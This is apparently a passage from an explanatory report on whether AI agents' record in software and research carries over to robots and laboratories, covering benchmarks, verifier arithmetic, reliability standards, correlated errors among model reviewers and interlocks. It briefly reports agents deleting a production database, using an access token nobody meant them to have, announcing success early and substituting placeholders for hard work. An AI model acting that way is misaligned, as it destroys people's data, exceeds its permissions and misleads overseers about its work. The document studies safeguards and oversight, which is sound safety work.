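Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so these are not the rates to expect in a home. The comparison is still valuable because only the form of the test changed, not the model or the situation. Good behaviour in text was a poor guide to behaviour with a robot, which matters because most safety testing of language models uses text.

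### How well coding skill predicts robot skill

The table lists some of these results next to the same model's score on digital work. GPT-5's coding score comes from Steel.dev's collection of leaderboards, and GPT-6 Astra's comes from Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*.

| Model | Physical or simulated task | Successes | Digital test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Butter-Bench, real robot | 9 of 30 | Aider, coding | 88% |
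| GPT-6 Astra | Block into bowl, real arm | 19 of 20 | 30 Android programming tasks | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Puzzle piece into slot, real arm | 2 of 20 | 30 Android programming tasks | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Ten tasks, simulated humanoid | 43 of 100 | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% |

GPT-5 looks far better at digital work than at physical work, and Fable 5.2 looks about equally good at both. Whether Astra looks better with a robot arm or with code depends on what the arm has to pick up. Its Android score is also uncertain, with a range of 13% to 42%. These percentages mostly reflect how hard each set of tasks was, so a coding score doesn't predict how often a robot will succeed.

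Language models that score higher on coding benchmarks also tend to do better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 21 models on 13 coding benchmarks and on the company's own index of robot tests. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the models came in the same order on both. Some correlation is expected, because these models control robots by writing code.

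The newest leading models don't fit the pattern as well. In Playground's index, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which makes its odds against any given rival about nine times higher than predicted. Between two versions of Gemini 4, coding scores rose a lot, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Playground believes that some companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, but concedes that public results can't confirm this.

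If Playground is right, coding scores will become a worse guide as more companies do the same. Training for robots didn't obviously help in Butter-Bench. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which was tuned for this kind of reasoning, scored 27%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%. But Gemini ER 1.5 may have been built on a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

On the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the best language model succeeds in one attempt out of ten. Each attempt takes roughly 3 minutes and costs $11.50 in tokens, so each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115, including the nine failures. This excludes the cost of anything the robot breaks, spills or drops. Playground calculates that if progress since September continues for another year, the best model will finish nine in ten tasks, at about $12 each, because it will fail less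 often. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and at the slower pace of the past two years the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks.

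## What the record from software and science shows about physical settings

Failed attempts at Carlini's compiler and the Cohen–Lenstra proof used little besides computing time, while a robot that fails can break something. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What checked the work | Cost of a wrong attempt | Could anyone undo it? | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | compiler, screenshots | computing time | yes | wrote the instructions | showed web pages, with many faults |
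| Carlini's compiler | tests, comparison with GCC | computing time | yes | built the tests | compiled Linux, with some help from GCC |
| Bun | 60,624 tests, reviewing agents | computing time | yes, before release | one engineer supervised | replaced the old version, with 19 regressions |
| Messages API | the old version, on live requests | computing time | yes, before the switch | reviewed it for months | replaced the old version |
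| PocketOS | nothing | a weekend of lost bookings | only from off-site backups | nothing until afterwards | deleted the production database |
| Cohen–Lenstra proof | Lean | computing time | yes | a mathematician guided the agents | proved one case |
| Co-Scientist and Robin | laboratory tests | days or weeks, and materials | no, but repeatable | chose most candidates, ran the tests | several candidates worked |
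| A-Lab, 2023 | software that read X-ray graphs | a sample and furnace time | no, but repeatable | made repairs, later corrected the readings | made 36 of 57 targets |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | a program before, a glow after | about $10 of ingredients and a day | no, but repeatable | prepared solutions, loaded machines | made protein 40% more cheaply |
| Anthropic's shop | its balance, customers' complaints | money and stock | rarely | restocked the shop | lost money, then improved |
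| Butter-Bench | the model's own view of the room | a delay or a fall downstairs | not always | set the tasks | best model 40%, people 95% |

The clearest successes came where a strong verifier judged every attempt and wrong attempts had almost no consequences. Sakana's AI Scientist showed that low stakes alone weren't enough. The record has almost no cases where a strong verifier was available but each mistake did lasting damage, because people have sensibly avoided giving agents such work. The lack of cases isn't evidence that agents would fail at it.

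Anyone who argues from these cases that agents could run a chemical plant needs three premises:

1. Agents did well in software and research.
2. They did well because checks caught their mistakes cheaply and people could undo them.
3. The plant has the same features.

Agents did well, though the record probably overstates how well. Companies have more reason to publish a successful project than an outage, and some successes, including the A-Lab's, turned out to be smaller when outsiders examined them.

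There is also good evidence that easy checking contributed to the agents' success, because in some projects the check changed while the model stayed the same. Carlini's agents got their compiler to build the Linux kernel once they could compare it with GCC, and comparing the two versions of the Messages API exposed faults that its tests had missed. But the models mattered too, since an earlier Claude model had fallen well short when trying to build the same compiler.

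The premise about the plant is the weakest, and nobody can settle it for physical settings in general because they vary too much. Ginkgo's tiny wells had most of the advantages of a sandbox, while a furnace full of molten steel has few of them. Physical results can also be hard to interpret, as in the dispute over the A-Lab's X-ray graphs.

### What a check is worth over 100 steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps, and each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of being right. A check passes all correct work and 5% of wrong work. The agent retries each step until an attempt passes.

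An attempt passes the check with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905.

Wrong work makes up 0.005 of that, so the share of accepted steps that are wrong is 0.005/0.905, or 0.55%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

(1 − 0.00552)^100 ≈ 57%.

Without the check or the retries, the chance of getting all 100 steps right would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The check improves the chance of success as much as switching to an agent that makes one-eighteenth as many mistakes would.

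The table adds a weaker check, which passes half of all wrong work.

| | No check | Passes 5% of wrong work | Passes 50% of wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted steps that are wrong | 10% | 0.55% | 5.3% |
| Chance that all 100 steps are right | 0.003% | 57% | 0.4% |
| Wrong attempts along the way | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Wrong attempts the check catches | 0 | 10.5 | 5.3 |

With the weaker check, only about one job in 220 ends up error-free. A reviewer can easily be as poor as that check. Sakana's automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 65%, which is closer to the weaker check than to the stronger one.

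The number of wrong attempts hardly depends on the check, and is one higher with the better check because it forces more retries. In a sandbox, the ten or so that it catches use a little computing time. On a physical machine, all eleven are carried out before the check can reject them. If the step is to heat a sample, for example, the check rejects the attempt after the sample has overheated. If one wrong action in 100 does permanent damage, a job with eleven wrong actions has roughly a 10% chance of causing some.

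Checking the plan before the machine acts is much more useful. If this check also missed only 5% of mistakes, the machine would carry out about one wrong action in every two jobs. But mistakes are usually harder to see in a plan than in a result, which is how Ginkgo's plate containing only sugars got through.

These figures assume that every retry has the same chance of success. In practice, as the pass^k results suggested, agents often fail the same task repeatedly. An agent might also average 90% but always fail the same ten steps. It would retry each one until the better check let a wrong attempt through, which takes 20 attempts on average. The job would end with ten wrong steps, after about 200 wrong attempts instead of eleven.

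A limit on retries prevents most of this. If the agent has to call a person after three rejections, it makes about 29 wrong attempts at those ten steps, and one or two of them pass the check. An agent in charge of a machine should therefore give up earlier than Carlini's agents, which could keep trying with little harm.

### How long a clean record has to be

Eleven wrong actions may be tolerable if none is dangerous, so the rate of dangerous actions matters most. That rate is also the hardest to measure, because a system may run for a long time before its first dangerous action.

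If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 4.6/n at 99% confidence.

The published accounts of the A-Lab's first 2,455 samples mention no serious accident. Even if there was none, by the rule the rate could still be as high as about one in 800 samples, or two serious accidents a year at the laboratory's pace over those 18 months.

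Engineers require much lower failure rates when lives depend on a system. The international standard IEC 61508 covers automatic protection, such as a system that opens a relief valve when a reactor vessel gets too hot. It has four safety integrity levels, the fourth being the strictest. For protection that acts only occasionally, each level limits the chance of failure per demand, meaning each time the protection is needed. For protection that works continuously, each level limits dangerous failures per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate how long a failure-free record is needed to show that a system meets each limit. The table gives their figures for 95% confidence, with the hours converted to years for a single machine.

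| Level | Failures per demand, below | Demands without a failure | Failures per hour, below | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

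These levels apply to an agent only if people rely on it to prevent harm. A hundred identical machines could collect the record needed for level 1 in about four months, but they would need 34 years for level 3, and by then the model would be long out of date. Developers now release new models every few months, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count because the new model may fail where the old one didn't.

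The record also has to come from the right conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, several times what level 3 requires. They reply that those hours count only if future inputs have a distribution identical to that of past ones and somebody would have noticed every failure. The distributions have to be identical because the required failure rates are so low. If one input in a thousand is of a new kind, and the system fails on all inputs of that kind, its failure rate is one in a thousand, however clean its past record.

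It can be hard to know what counts as a new input. In another example, developers assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that software meets the strictest reliability targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, a target suited to flight controls. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six programs that had improved steadily as programmers removed bugs, and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000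 years of testing.

They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly, which suits some laboratories. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A language model might need ten seconds per decision, which would raise the total to 132 years, but a thousand copies running in parallel could finish in about seven weeks. This requires a simulator that presents realistic situations and distinguishes right decisions from wrong ones, and few laboratories have one.

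The standard also relies on more than testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but notes that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The standard also recommends methods for developing the software, which are harder to apply to a language model because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. IEC's draft third edition adds a clarification about artificial intelligence to the standard's scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the edition's expected date.

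### Why copies of a model are poor checks on each other

A second check reduces errors only to the extent that it catches mistakes the first one missed. In the 100-step job, suppose the second check also misses 5% of wrong work. If the two checks miss mistakes independently, only 0.25% of wrong work gets past both, and the chance of an error-free job rises from 57% to 97%. If they miss exactly the same mistakes, the chance stays at 57%. If the second catches half of what the first missed, the chance is 76%.

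Engineers tested this assumption long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and the computer uses the majority answer. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides when to launch an anti-missile interceptor, then ran every program on a million test cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

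The students had worked separately, but they had the same misconceptions. Several forgot, for example, that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may help less than the theory predicts, and they had tested just one fairly small program.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents, using five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They drew a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller if the points are nearly in a line.

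Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But the average is misleading because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. The 95th percentile, which that program doesn't affect much, fell only from 429 failures to 419, because voting didn't remove most of the mistakes that the programs shared.

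Copies of a single model share even more failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which is also where an independent check on a dangerous machine matters most.

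Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

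A simple formula estimates how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 judges. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those answers may have been defensible, since Kohli counted as right whatever most of 100 people had chosen and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

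Using a different company's model as the reviewer probably helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. This is weak evidence, because Song couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, and the other model may have been the better reviewer.

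It is better still to check an agent's work using different information, as Bun's reviewers did when they consulted the old code. Readings from a thermometer or scale can reveal an agent's mistakes because they don't depend on its training.

### Making physical mistakes cheaper

Lessons from the software record can still apply to physical settings. Engineers can give a physical setting some of the advantages of a sandbox, and did so long before AI agents existed.

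Simulation lets an agent make many of its mistakes before it touches the machine. The eleven wrong attempts in the 100-step job would use only computing time if the agent worked through the steps in a simulator and ran only the final version on the machine. This works only if the simulator is accurate in the ways that matter for the job. The difference between Ginkgo's plates and its larger tubes was favorable, but a stand-in for real conditions can also make a dangerous reaction look mild.

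Interlocks block an action no matter what the model requests. For example, a furnace may have a switch that cuts the power above a certain temperature. The scope of an ISO/IEC technical report (2024) includes the use of safety functions without AI to protect equipment controlled by AI. A simple interlock is much easier to test than an agent. Engineers can trigger a temperature switch 3,000 times in a few days, which is enough to support level 3 if the switch never fails and the test conditions match real use. Updating the model also doesn't change the switch.

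An interlock switch and a language model are also unlikely to fail for the same reason. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence for separately written programs but accept it for hardware with separate housings and power supplies. If an agent makes a dangerous request once in 1,000 actions, and the interlock fails once in 1,000 demands, a dangerous request gets through once in a million actions. This holds only if the agent can't switch off the interlock, and agents can find access they weren't meant to have, as the one at PocketOS did when it found a token nobody had meant it to use.

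An interlock gives less protection against an agent that makes many bad requests. An interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years if it gets one demand a year, but about once every three years if it gets one a day. Like the volume limits in Ginkgo's program, an interlock also covers only dangers that somebody foresaw.

Releasing an agent in stages limits the damage it can do while people collect a record. A laboratory might start the agent on tiny amounts of harmless materials and let it move on after 300 runs without a serious mistake, which is evidence that the rate of such mistakes is below one in 100. But work with larger amounts can fail in new ways, so each stage needs its own record. A large tank, for example, loses heat more slowly than a small flask and can keep getting hotter.

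Driverless cars are the best example of this approach. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, tested its cars in simulation and on closed tracks, then on public roads with a person ready to take over. It removed the person only after that, one area at a time. By mid-2025, its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and it reported far fewer injuries than human drivers cause on similar roads.

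That evidence came from the cars' own miles, but even 100 million miles are too few to show that the cars cause no more deaths than ordinary traffic. Roughly one person dies per 80 million miles driven in the United States, so by the 3/n rule, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. It can measure injuries much sooner because they are more common.

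One company's driving record is also weak evidence about another company's cars. In October 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, and a rule requiring every car to do it would have caused the same injury. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

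### What carries over to a laboratory or factory

Many of the coordination methods should carry over to physical settings. Carlini's locks, one for each task, would work equally well for agents that share a set of furnaces. Sumner's trial on three files improved the rules before 1,445 more files depended on them, and a lab could use a small batch in the same way. Planners that divide jobs among workers should also be useful wherever the jobs are independent.

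Methods that depend on freely copying the work won't carry over to physical settings. Cursor gave each worker its own copy of the code, but a laboratory can't do the same with a half-finished sample. Cursor also let agents leave small errors for others to fix, which made sense when every error was a line of text. In a laboratory, another agent might use a contaminated solution before anyone fixes the error. Errors would then be amplified through materials as well as messages.

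Agents have announced success too early, approved wrong work, replaced difficult parts with empty placeholders and used access that nobody meant to give them. A laboratory can test for each of these failures before it lets an agent control any equipment. For example, it might leave a sample out of a rack and see whether the agent still reports a measurement for it.

Failure rates from software and science don't carry over to physical settings. With the same robot arm, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate differed enormously between handling a block and handling a puzzle piece, so a failure rate from bug fixing can't predict how often an agent will open the wrong valve.

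A laboratory therefore has to measure how often its own agent requests dangerous actions, and interlocks can help. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and the interlocks block 20 dangerous ones, the laboratory learns, without an accident, that its agent makes a dangerous request about once in 500 actions. It would learn much less from a log that recorded only accidents.
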